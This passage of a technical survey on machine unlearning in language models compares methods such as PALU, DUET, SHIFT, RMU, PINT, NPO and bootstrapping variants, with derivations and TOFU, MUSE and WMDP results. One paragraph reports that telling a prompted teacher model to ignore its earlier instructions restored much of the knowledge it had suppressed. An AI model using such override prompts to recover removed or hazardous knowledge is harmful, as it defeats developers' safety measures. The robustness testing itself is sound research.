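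Entesari and colleagues (2025) proposed PDU, a method that pushes the distribution towards this flat state over the whole vocabulary. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested it on TOFU in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*. On Llama 2, the fluency score was 0.48 after PDU, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model. On Llama 3.1, the corresponding scores were 0.81 and 0.89, so flattening the whole vocabulary does not always ruin the text.

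Their own method, PALU, flattens only the tokens that the original model considered most likely. At each position it treats, it takes the $K$ tokens with the highest logits in the original model, a set $V_{\mathrm{top}}$ that stays fixed during training, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in V_{\mathrm{top}}} (z_i - c)^2$$

where $z_i$ is the current logit of token $i$. The loss pulls all $K$ logits towards the same value $c$. Tokens with equal logits have equal probabilities after the softmax, so "mechanic" loses its lead over the other candidates. A low value of $c$ also reduces the total probability of the $K$ tokens compared with the rest of the vocabulary. PALU applies this loss only to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase and holds the ordinary words around it close to the original model's predictions.

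PALU performed much better than PDU on TOFU. The benchmark's test against the retrained model gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the two models are harder to tell apart. On Llama 2, PALU scored 0.71 and PDU scored 0.002. PALU also scored 0.81 for fluency and almost matched the retrained model's score for general usefulness.

Most of the tokens in the flat part of the distribution can't be plausible trades, because the best value of $K$ was about 5,000, nearly a sixth of Llama 2's vocabulary. With $K = 1$, the model's usefulness fell almost to zero. Zhai and colleagues found that flattening the whole vocabulary was about as effective for forgetting as flattening 5,000 tokens, but took more computation. PALU's advantage over PDU must therefore come partly from its other features, such as treating only a few positions and choosing $c$ well.

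In PALU's tests, the best choice of $c$ was the average of all the logits in the vocabulary. Tokens ranked just below the top 5,000 probably start above that average, and the loss doesn't constrain them. If their logits stay where they are, these tokens end up ranked above the flattened ones. PALU therefore does little to control which word replaces "mechanic". The surrounding words keep the sentence fluent, and the model's other training determines the replacement.

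Flattening can also go too far. A common privacy test measures whether a model's outputs show more or less sign of training on the forgotten texts than on comparable new ones. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and lower scores mean less sign of training on the forgotten texts. On Llama 3.1, the retrained model scored 0.36 and the PALU model 0.14. A score this low can reveal the deletion. Zhai and colleagues attribute the low score to PALU's design, which puts strong suppression ahead of an exact match with the retrained model.

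### An estimate of the retrained model

If the retrained model is the standard, its probabilities would be the ideal substitute for a wrong label. With them, a developer would know how far to lower the probability of "mechanic" and which other trades to raise. But they are hard to estimate without retraining.

Eldan and Russinovich made an early attempt in 2023, in *Who's Harry Potter?*. They first trained a copy of the model further on the Harry Potter books, to obtain a "reinforced" model that knew them even better. Any token whose logit rose as a result was presumably connected with the books. The method, as Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, describe it, subtracts this excess:

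$$z_{\mathrm{target}} = z - \alpha \max(0,\; z_{\mathrm{reinforced}} - z)$$

Here $z$ is the original model's logit and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The original model then trains on these targets by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities. If extra training on the invented author raises "mechanic" but not "baker", the target lowers "mechanic" and leaves "baker" unchanged. The output is still a fluent sentence about a job, which explains why Yao and colleagues complained of false answers about Harry Potter.

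#### A teacher that pretends not to know

DUET gets its targets from a prompt. Zhong and colleagues put an instruction before each question, telling the original model to respond as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The model with this instruction refuses to answer and serves as the teacher, while the same model without the instruction is the student. The student learns to match the teacher's raw logits for the teacher's 1,000 most likely tokens at the start of the answer. It is also trained this way on unrelated questions. The instruction should not change the teacher's answers to these, so the student learns to keep its own answers unchanged.

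The teacher is acting as instructed, so its probabilities don't really estimate what retraining would give. After training, the student's most likely opening tokens include "None" and "Unfortunately". DUET is therefore a form of refusal training, but it uses numerical scores for many tokens, while ordinary refusal training uses a single correct token. The two methods' results differed greatly. The table gives the overlap with correct answers, where a lower score on Harry Potter means more forgetting.

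| What the model trained on | Harry Potter questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 84.3 |
| Full text of refusals | 31.9 | 73.5 |
| First token of refusals | 27.7 | 66.8 |
| Teacher's logits | 3.5 | 69.3 |
| Teacher's logits, plus unrelated questions | 4.3 | 78.3 |

Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer information in the teacher's logits, but one of their own tests complicates this explanation. Matching only the teacher's highest logit reduced the score on a larger set of 500 Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 5.7, about as far as matching 1,000 logits did (6.1). The score on unrelated questions was lower with one logit (63.2) than with 1,000 (76.3). Matching more logits seems to protect other knowledge more than it helps the model forget.

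Training the behaviour into the weights also made it harder to switch off. When the researchers told the prompted teacher to ignore its earlier instructions, its score on the 500 questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost the original level. DUET's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal because it determines the substitute. When the instruction was "Do not answer any question", the trained model forgot less about Harry Potter and lost much more of its other knowledge. The format of the training questions matters too. When the model was tested on continuing passages, DUET still suppressed most of the Harry Potter material, but the model's score on unrelated passages fell from 65.8 to 55.3. Training on passage continuation fixed this.

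DUET overshoots what retraining would achieve, scoring 4.3, far below the 28.9 of MUSE's retrained model. The two scores come from different models and are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests systematic refusal more than a lack of knowledge.

#### Half a step towards retraining

Luong and Chen's method, SHIFT, does aim at the retrained model. It applies when a model was fine-tuned in a separate stage and the developer still has the weights from before that stage, $\theta_b$. Fine-tuning on all the data produced the current weights, $\theta_0$, while using only the retain set would have produced the retrained weights, $\theta_r$.

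The idea is easiest to follow under a simplifying assumption, that the model's logits change in proportion to its weights. The total change during fine-tuning then splits into a part $r$ that the retain set accounts for and a remainder $f$ that only the forget set can explain:

$$\theta_0 = \theta_b + r + f, \qquad \theta_r = \theta_b + r$$

SHIFT first shrinks the change by half, giving $\theta_b + \tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}f$. The model now knows less about every author. Next comes a short period of training on the retain set, which Luong and Chen call healing. It restores $r$ but has no data from which to restore $f$, so the weights become

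$$\theta_b + r + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

This is halfway between the current model and the retrained one, $\theta_r$, so doubling the change would reach $\theta_r$. Shrinking and healing don't change a model that is already at $\theta_r$, so the procedure has a natural stopping point.

Real networks don't behave so simply. SHIFT uses the shrunken and healed model only to compare its predictions with the current model's, then discards it. Suppose "mechanic" falls from 90% to 30% and "baker" rises from 1% to 5%. Doubling these changes on a logarithmic scale divides "mechanic" by 9 and multiplies "baker" by 25, giving 10% and 25% before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. SHIFT trains the current model towards these new probabilities on the forget set, while a second loss term keeps its predictions on the retain set as they were. It then repeats the process from the updated model, for four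 rounds in all.

Luong and Chen compared the resulting models with retrained ones on nine versions of TOFU, using four measures of forgetting that run from 0 to 1. SHIFT differed from the retrained model by 0.019 on average. The next-best method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is related to gradient ascent but gentler, differed by 0.071. PDU, which uses a flat distribution, differed by 0.106, and a DPO method that trains refusals differed by 0.215. The competing methods ran with default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

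One experiment with SHIFT tested the value of naming a substitute by keeping the instructions to lower certain tokens and removing those to raise others. In the version of TOFU used for this test, the distance from the retrained model rose from 0.016 to 0.060. Lowering "mechanic" by the right amount was not enough without some guidance about what to put in its place.

The evidence for the healing step was weaker. Although the theory depends on this step, leaving it out hardly changed the results at the normal learning rate and made a clear difference only at twice that rate. SHIFT also did less well on real text. For the news articles in MUSE, it reduced word-for-word copying nearly to the retrained model's level. But on questions about the facts in those articles, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.64 before unlearning and 0.33 for the retrained model, so most of the knowledge it should have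 removed remained.

SHIFT's substitute is the most fully specified of these, since it gives a probability for each of the leading candidates at every position in the answer. But it requires the model's earlier weights. The method therefore can't be used on anything the model learned in its original training, because no earlier copy contains everything except the unwanted material.

### Disturbing the internal states

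The remaining approach is to change the model's internal representation of the text and let the rest of the network produce whatever output results, without specifying that output. This representation is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the preceding text and passes through successive layers of the network before predicting a token.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, works this way. It picks a random direction $u$ and a size $c$, then trains the model so that its representations of the forget set at a chosen layer all move towards the same point, $cu$. With $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ as the representations of $m$ positions in the text, each a list of $d$ numbers, the loss is

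$$\frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert z_j - cu \rVert^2$$

A second loss term keeps the representations of the retain set close to their original values. The developer has to choose a layer and a strength, but doesn't need a refusal, an unrelated sentence or a set of target probabilities.

Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect on an answer with a TOFU question about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive identical representations for both parents, so the model has to treat them alike, for example by giving them the same job or no job. No one has chosen which of these will happen, and the result can vary widely, as the earlier findings of gibberish on some hazardous questions and invented content on others show.

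RMU can still be effective. Zhong and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.9%, where guessing gives 25%, while general knowledge barely declined. Without the retain set, general knowledge also fell to the level of guessing. On TOFU, Luong and Chen measured a distance of 0.111 between the RMU model and the retrained model, similar to PDU's.

#### Breaking the link to the next word

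Sending every representation to one point destroys more information than necessary. To reproduce "florist", the model needs only the information about the next word in its representation of the preceding text. Shkabrii and colleagues designed a method called PINT to remove that information while letting the representations differ in other ways.

PINT uses a measure of statistical dependence known as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $m$ positions in the forget set, it compares every position with every other. One table, $K$, records how similar the two internal representations are, and another, $L$, records whether the next token is the same. The measure is

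$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where the matrix $H$ subtracts averages and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the product. The value is high when positions with the same next token tend to have similar representations. With a suitable measure of similarity, the underlying quantity is zero exactly when the representation carries no information about the next token. Training lowers this value on the forget set and, as in RMU, keeps the representations of the retain set close to the original ones.

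Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and memorisation. Let $\mathrm{EM}$ be the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly from the true preceding text, and $\mathrm{EM}_\perp$ the share it would get right if the next token were drawn at random from the forget set. Then

$$\mathrm{EM} - \mathrm{EM}_\perp \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$$

where $C$ depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change as its representations change. Reducing the dependence therefore limits how much text the model can reproduce, as long as $C$ does not grow to compensate. In their experiments it never cancelled the improvement.

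They also show that whenever RMU's loss is small, this measure of dependence is small too, but the reverse does not hold. An experiment with 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university subjects, shows why this matters. The models had to forget the occupations of 256 people and remember what the same people had studied. RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on those occupations nearly to chance. With RMU, accuracy on university subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%, while with PINT it was 97%.

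PINT can produce answers much like a retrained model's. When asked about the jobs of two parents, a florist and a game developer, the retrained model answered with a doctor and a military officer, and the PINT model with an actor and a professor of literature. Nobody wrote these substitutes or estimated their probabilities. Once the link to the memorised words was gone, the PINT model produced its answer from general knowledge of what parents do for a living.

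However, the loss does not guarantee such an answer. Full independence would remove far more than the retrained model lacks. Zhai and colleagues found that retrained models correctly predict 62% to 67% of the tokens in forgotten TOFU answers, because much of any answer consists of grammar and words from the question. Under full independence, the figure would be about 1%, so the developer has to stop well short of that. Shkabrii and colleagues found that PINT's answers about the forget set become less fluent as the forgetting gets stronger. For the example with the actor and the professor, they chose the strength at which overall forgetting was closest to the retrained model's. Outside a benchmark, developers usually have no retrained model to guide that choice.

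## Why does suppressing one answer make similar answers more likely?

Many unlearning methods lower the probability of an unwanted answer without specifying a substitute. Because a softmax makes the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. Under gradient ascent, most of that increase tends to go to alternatives that were already likely. In a language model, these are often other ways of saying the same thing.

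### One step of gradient ascent

Gradient ascent minimises the logarithm of the unwanted answer's probability. For a single target token $t$, this is

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. The derivative is $1 - p_t$ for the target's own logit and $-p_j$ for the logit of any other token. Suppose that training could change each logit independently. A step of size $\eta$ would then give

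$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1 - p_t), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

Suppressing a target token lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for reinforcement learning, where a poor reward lowers the probability of the tokens that earned it.

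Suppose a model completes "Her father was a" with "mechanic" 70% of the time, "repairman" 20% and "baker" 10%, where each word is one token. Suppressing "mechanic" with $\eta = 1$ changes the three logits by −0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.519, 0.244 and 0.111. Dividing these by their sum, 0.873, gives new probabilities of about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. "Repairman" gains three quarters of the probability that "mechanic" loses.

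Repeating the step makes the pattern stronger. The last column shows the probability "repairman" would have if it had kept its original two-to-one ratio to "baker".

| Steps | "mechanic" | "repairman" | "baker" | "repairman" at a fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 28.0% | 12.7% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 40.7% | 15.8% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 58.6% | 17.7% | 50.9% |
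| 4 | 8.0% | 76.6% | 15.4% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 88.6% | 9.7% | 65.5% |

Zhai and colleagues use the fixed ratio in their analysis of gradient ascent. They assume that the step lowers the target's logit and shifts all the others equally. The remaining tokens then share the lost probability in proportion to what they had. If the target's probability falls from $p_t$ to zero, a synonym's probability rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$, which is two thirds in the example.

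Suppressing one token leaves the probability ratios between the others unchanged if only the target's logit changes, as when a filter subtracts a penalty from one word's score. If gradient ascent updates the logits directly, each step multiplies the ratio between two other tokens by $e^{\eta(p_s - p_o)}$, where $p_s$ and $p_o$ are their probabilities and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The ratio therefore hardly changes while both probabilities are small. If a model has memorised a sentence and gives the next word 99%, the alternatives share only 1%, so their ratios stay nearly fixed at first. This approximation fails once one alternative has become likely.

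The table also shows "baker" rising to 17.7% and then falling back below its starting value. RRV and colleagues' formula for small steps explains this. In the notation used here, the probability of another token $j$ changes by about

$$\Delta p_j \approx \eta\, p_j\,(p_j + p_t - S), \qquad S = \sum_k p_k^2$$

While the target has most of the probability, $p_t$ is larger than $S$ and all the other tokens gain probability. Once the target has almost none, a token gains only if its own probability exceeds $S$, which is true of the leading alternative but usually not of most others. Further steps then move probability from unlikely words to the leading alternative, although the loss was only meant to suppress "mechanic".

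In reinforcement learning, this shift toward similar answers can be useful. RRV and colleagues consider a model that knows several ways to solve a mathematics problem. When one way fails, its probability moves to the others, and hardly any goes to nonsense. But in unlearning, the developer also wants to remove the other ways of reaching the same answer.

### Labels exclude one another, but paraphrases don't

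The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier that gives a picture 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "truck". After five steps, it gives "dog" 89%. A retrained model might be less sure. But the labels exclude one another, so any probability taken from "cat" goes to a wrong label, and no wrong label reveals that the picture shows a cat.

A classifier can still shift the forgotten label's probability to the wrong alternatives. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning on choices from a fixed list, compares the total probability removed from the forgotten options with the total removed in a reference model. Two models can match on that total but distribute the probability differently among the remaining options. A classifier that distributes it wrongly will differ from the retrained model, but this does not bring back the forgotten label. Labels with overlapping meanings are a rare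 exception. For example, ImageNet's usual thousand labels include both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and suppressing one could well raise the other.

In language such overlap is normal. The probability that a model states a fact is the sum over all the strings that express it:

$$P(\text{fact}) = \sum_{y \in M} P(y)$$

Here $M$ contains "mechanic", "repairman" and every other suitable wording. Gradient ascent lowers one term of this sum. In the table, the combined probability of "mechanic" and "repairman" starts at 90%, falls to a low of 82% after three steps and returns to 90% after five. By then the model almost never outputs "mechanic", but its answers give the fact as often as before.

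The same can happen with whole sentences. Suppose a model may answer "He was a mechanic" or "He repaired cars". The sentences first differ at the second word, where "was" has a probability of 70% and "repaired" has 20%. One step of gradient ascent on the first sentence's loss lowers the probability of "was" and raises that of "repaired" to 28%. If the logits after each prefix can change independently, the step doesn't affect the probabilities of the words after "He repaired", so the second sentence becomes 40% more likely.

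Yi Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term "squeezing effect" for a counterintuitive result of badly applied gradient ascent. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* adopts the term to describe how probability moves from a suppressed answer to likely alternatives with a similar meaning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists the effect as a significant failure of methods based on negative preference optimisation (NPO).

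Squeezing preserves the fact meant to be forgotten only if the likely alternatives also express it. This is common for facts that a model has learned well, because it can usually phrase them in several ways. But if the model's second most likely answer after "mechanic" is "baker", squeezing produces a wrong answer, much as it does in the classifier.

The model's usefulness score fell when PALU flattened only the top token, and Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the model switching to synonyms. But the score covers questions outside the forget set, so the drop is poor evidence of where a forgotten word's probability went.

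### Words that fall together

A real network can't set each logit freely. It computes an internal vector $h$ from the preceding text and gets the logit of token $v$ by multiplying $h$ with an output vector $w_v$ that belongs to that token:

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. This mismatch is known as the softmax bottleneck. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes it as limiting both the distributions a model can express and the training signal that passes back through the output layer.

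The bottleneck matters for squeezing because a change to $h$ moves many logits at once. If gradient ascent changes only $h$, and $\bar w = \sum_j p_j w_j$ is the average output vector weighted by probability, each logit changes by

$$\Delta z_v = -\eta\; w_v \cdot (w_t - \bar w)$$

A token whose output vector resembles the target's tends to fall along with it. This works against the squeezing effect.

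Suppose that in the earlier example "mechanic" has the output vector (1, 0), "repairman" has the similar vector (0.8, 0.6) and "baker" has the vector (0, 1). With $\eta = 1$, the logits now change by −0.14, +0.02 and +0.22, and the probabilities become 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. "Repairman" barely gains, and most of the lost probability goes to "baker". With free logits, most of it went to "repairman".

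If all the output vectors had length one and were at right angles to one another, the formula would reduce to the free step. The free step can describe a small classifier exactly, because ten labels can have such vectors when the last internal vector has 512 entries, as in a common classifier for CIFAR-10. It cannot exactly describe a language model with 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, because at most 4,096 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space.

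However, shared directions do not reliably protect against paraphrases. Words that fit the same contexts tend to have similar output vectors, so "baker" may be nearly as close to "mechanic" as "repairman" is. And "He repaired cars" diverges from "He was a mechanic" at "repaired" and "was", which have little in common. If two such sentences fall together, the effect has to come from weights deeper in the network. Ren's thesis includes a separate similarity factor for this, which measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. If two sentences are similar in this sense, lowering one also lowers the other, and normalisation pushes the second one back up. The outcome may also depend on how the model learned the two wordings.

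#### What experiments show about the bottleneck

The formula above is a derivation, and the measurements of the bottleneck come from ordinary language modelling rather than unlearning. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured how much of the training signal for the logits reaches the rest of the network. In five families of models, including Llama 3, the output layer removed 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude. The remaining signal had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal for the correct token kept its sign, but the next few large components became much weaker, and a larger share of the remaining signal fell on unlikely tokens as noise.

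Gradient ascent on a text reverses this signal, so the output layer removes the same share of it. Noise on unlikely tokens might then contribute to the gibberish that gradient ascent can produce. But Godey and Artzi did not study unlearning, and they used web pages, where the model is often unsure of the next word. The share could be different for memorised text, where the model gives nearly all the probability to one token.

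They also tested whether vocabulary size matters in itself. They invented a trivial language in which every text repeats a single symbol, and trained the same small network on versions with 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Its internal vector had 576 entries throughout, which in theory is enough for any of these vocabularies. The network learned the smaller versions, but with the largest vocabulary it failed at every learning rate they tried. Each symbol appeared less often in the larger versions, though still about 300 times in the largest. This is good evidence that a large vocabulary can make learning harder, but it may not make forgetting harder to the same degree.

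The bottleneck limits what a model can express less than its name suggests. Godey and Artzi prove that even a two-entry internal vector is enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any desired precision. So a language model can in principle give "mechanic" the same probability as the retrained model does when "mechanic" is still the top choice, but it is difficult to reach the right weights by training.

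### Collapse, and a gentler loss

In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1 - p_t$, which shrinks to zero as $p_t$ approaches one. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of this gradient, so the updates grow as the token becomes less likely. When a model gives a memorised word a probability of 0.99, the gradient's size is only 0.01. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.001, the size is 0.999, and it stays near one as the probability falls further. The unlearning loss has no minimum, since the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit.

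Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the authors in TOFU, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero. The model briefly became more like the retrained model, then less like it, and its answers turned into gibberish.

A simple classifier with $K$ labels can explain the collapse. For an example the classifier has already forgotten, the gradient for the true label's weights is approximately the input, so every further step moves those weights by about the same amount. The distance from the original model can therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps. This argument doesn't depend on a large vocabulary or text output, so the runaway loss is a problem for classifiers too. The damage may be more visible in a language model because its shared weights also produce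 grammar.

Their remedy, NPO, adapts DPO by dropping the preferred answer and keeping only the rejected one. Let $r$ be the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability in the original model:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating the loss for one example gives

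$$\frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent, and the fraction in front is a weight. At the start, $r = 1$, so the weight is one and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ and the weight both approach zero. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at one and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

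The weight fades faster for longer answers. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has halved the probability of every token in a 50-token answer. Then $r = 2^{-50}$ and $r^{\beta} = 1/32$, so the weight is about 0.06. For a classifier that has halved the probability of a single label, the weight is still 0.97. A value of $\beta$ that stops training early on long texts may therefore hardly slow it down on labels.

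Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO also balanced forgetting and retention better in their test with a two-label classifier. On TOFU, it was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half or more of the data.

NPO still shifts probability toward the same answers as gradient ascent. For a single example, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. If each logit could change independently and the steps were small, the probabilities of "mechanic", "repairman" and "baker" would pass through the same sequence of values under both methods, but more and more slowly under NPO. NPO may stop at a point where the synonym "repairman" has already become the most likely answer.

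Other stopping rules can have the same weakness. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares the target token with only its $k$ most likely alternatives and counts it as suppressed once its share within this group falls to a chosen threshold. This gives training a clear end and leaves most of the distribution alone. But after five steps in the table, "mechanic" has a share of 1.7%, which would satisfy almost any threshold, even though "repairman" is at 89%.

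### Collapse and paraphrase in practice

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* examines both failures on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of the authors. The model always wrote the most probable next token. When asked what the parents of the author Takashi Nakamura did for a living, the original model correctly answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. After gradient ascent, the model only repeated "always", as described earlier. The probability of the true answer and the overlap with its wording both scored zero, so the forgetting looks perfect on these measures.

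After NPO, the typical failure was a fluent answer that still contained the fact. One question was which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original model generated the answer that she writes in English to reach a global audience, and the NPO model generated the answer that she mainly writes in English. The probability of the original wording had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, which counted as a large improvement on the automatic measures.

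A model that had never heard of the author might also guess English, so the study's comparison with a retrained model is better evidence than this example. The researchers collected alternative answers from the original model using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. They sorted the alternatives into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the least likely 40%. Another language model then judged how close each alternative was in meaning to the original answer.

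The most likely group of answers was the closest in meaning to the original answer. The NPO model's answers were slightly less close than this group but closer than the middle one, and considerably closer than the retrained model's answers. So they preserved more of the original meaning than ordinary guessing would explain. Because beam search looks for probable answers, even the least likely group probably contains fairly likely text, and the comparison leaves out most possible outputs.

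The researchers tracked the groups' probabilities during training. At first, both methods lowered the target answer and raised the most likely alternatives, as the free-logit calculation predicts. Under gradient ascent, the alternatives later lost probability too as the model broke down, but under NPO they remained elevated. In this setting, the effect of shared weights was too weak to cancel the increase from normalisation, though the study did not measure the two effects separately.

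### Suppressing the alternatives as well

The same study proposes two remedies, which treat the model's own favourite alternatives as further things to forget. The first, BS-T (bootstrapping on tokens), works at each position of the unwanted answer. It takes the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution $q$. It then mixes $q$ with the original target and lowers the log-probability of the whole mixture:

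$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v \tau_v \log p_v, \qquad \tau = (1-\lambda)\, e_t + \lambda\, q$$

Here $e_t$ puts all its weight on the target token, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the suppression goes to $q$. Training holds $\tau$ fixed within each step. The paper's theorem and proof give opposite signs for the extra term, but differentiating the loss directly shows that each logit changes by $\eta\,(p_v - \tau_v)$.

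In the example, let $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The logit of "repairman" now rises by 0.09 instead of 0.20, and its probability goes from 20% to 24% instead of 28%. With free logits, its logit would fall only if $\lambda$ exceeded the combined probability of the top $k$ tokens, which is often close to one.

Yet in the experiments, the target and the most likely alternatives both steadily lost probability under BS-T. Part of the alternatives' decline may come from the shared weights, whose effect can outweigh the loss's upward push on them once that push weakens.

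The second remedy, BS-S, works on whole answers. For every question in the forget set, it samples several answers to which the model assigns high probability and adds them to the texts to forget. BS-S can therefore suppress "He repaired cars", which BS-T might miss because it only changes the model's predictions along the original sentence. The sampling takes extra time, and the developer can repeat it during training as other answers become likely.

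The study combines forgetting and general usefulness into one score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. These are the results on TOFU for the smallest and largest models:

| Authors to forget | Model size | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 8B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
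| 1% | 1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 8B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S beats NPO in every row, sometimes by very little. BS-T usually matches NPO or does slightly better, but on a three-billion-parameter model that had to forget 5% of the authors, it scored 0.55 against NPO's 0.57. The larger model remains far from the retrained one under all three methods when it has to forget 1% of the authors.

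In the 10% setting with the smallest model, most of the gain in the combined score came from usefulness, which rose from 0.58 with NPO to 0.63 with BS-S. The score for forgetting alone rose only from 0.58 to 0.59, and NPO's 0.58 already matched the retrained model's score. If NPO really fails to remove paraphrases, this forgetting score is not sensitive enough to show it, even though one of its four parts measures the probability of a reworded answer.

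The clearest support for the remedies comes from the ratings of a language model used as a judge. In the 10% setting with the largest model, the judge rated the answers given after BS-T and BS-S as more natural and further in meaning from the originals than those given after the other methods.

On the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, BS-S and NPO again differed mostly in how much general knowledge the model kept. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 26% after BS-S and 27% after NPO, both close to guessing, but accuracy on general knowledge was 54% after BS-S and 44% after NPO.

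## Does making each token unlikely stop a model from producing the text?

Most unlearning methods for language models lower the probability of the tokens in a recorded text. The model may still produce that text, or the information in it, because it generates text under different conditions from those used to score the text in training.

A classifier doesn't have this gap between loss and output. Its forget loss on a cat picture is computed from the probability it gives "cat", and it returns the label with the highest probability. With ten labels, at least one must have a probability of 10% or more, so once "cat" falls below 10% (a loss above 2.3), the classifier can't answer "cat". *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how just lowering a single class's bias, the constant that the final layer adds to that class's logit, reduces accuracy on the forget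 set to zero. The paper treats this as a flaw in the usual tests because the rest of the network is unchanged, but the classifier's answers do change as its loss indicates.

### Scoring a text and writing one

Suppose the forget set contains the answer "Her father was a mechanic" to a question about the invented author. To compute the loss, the training program feeds the model the question and reads off the probability of "Her". It then feeds in the question followed by "Her" and reads off the probability of "father", and so on to the end. This procedure, called teacher forcing, scores every token given the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else.

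When the model generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier words instead of the true tokens. If it opens with "The author's father worked as a", the probability that "mechanic" comes next depends on that opening. Training on the recorded answer never computed this probability. It may still lower it, because the same weights produce the predictions in both contexts, but the loss doesn't ensure that.

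If the model samples each token according to its probability, its chance of writing exactly the recorded answer is the product of the teacher-forced probabilities. A total loss of $L$ nats therefore means a chance of $e^{-L}$, so a loss of 60 nats means a chance of about one in $10^{26}$.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so only the ranking of the tokens matters. A model can therefore reproduce a text that has a low overall probability. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of 55%, their combined loss is about 60, but greedy decoding reproduces all hundred because each is the most probable token at its position.

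### A bound on exact copying

Under sampling, a developer can cap the chance of an exact copy by controlling enough of its tokens. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* proves such a cap and builds a method on it, called MASC. At position $t$ of the recorded text, let $S_t$ be the $k$ most likely tokens other than the true one, $y_t$. The method compares the true token with this group only:

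$$\tilde p_t = \frac{e^{z_{y_t}}}{e^{z_{y_t}} + \sum_{v \in S_t} e^{z_v}}$$

A position counts as controlled if $\tilde p_t$ is at most some threshold $\rho$. If at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the $T$ positions are controlled, then

$$P(y \mid x) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha) T \rceil}$$

The full softmax has more terms in its denominator than $\tilde p_t$ does, so the true token's actual probability is at most $\tilde p_t$, which is at most $\rho$ at every controlled position. At the other positions, the probability is at most one. Multiplying these limits proves the bound.

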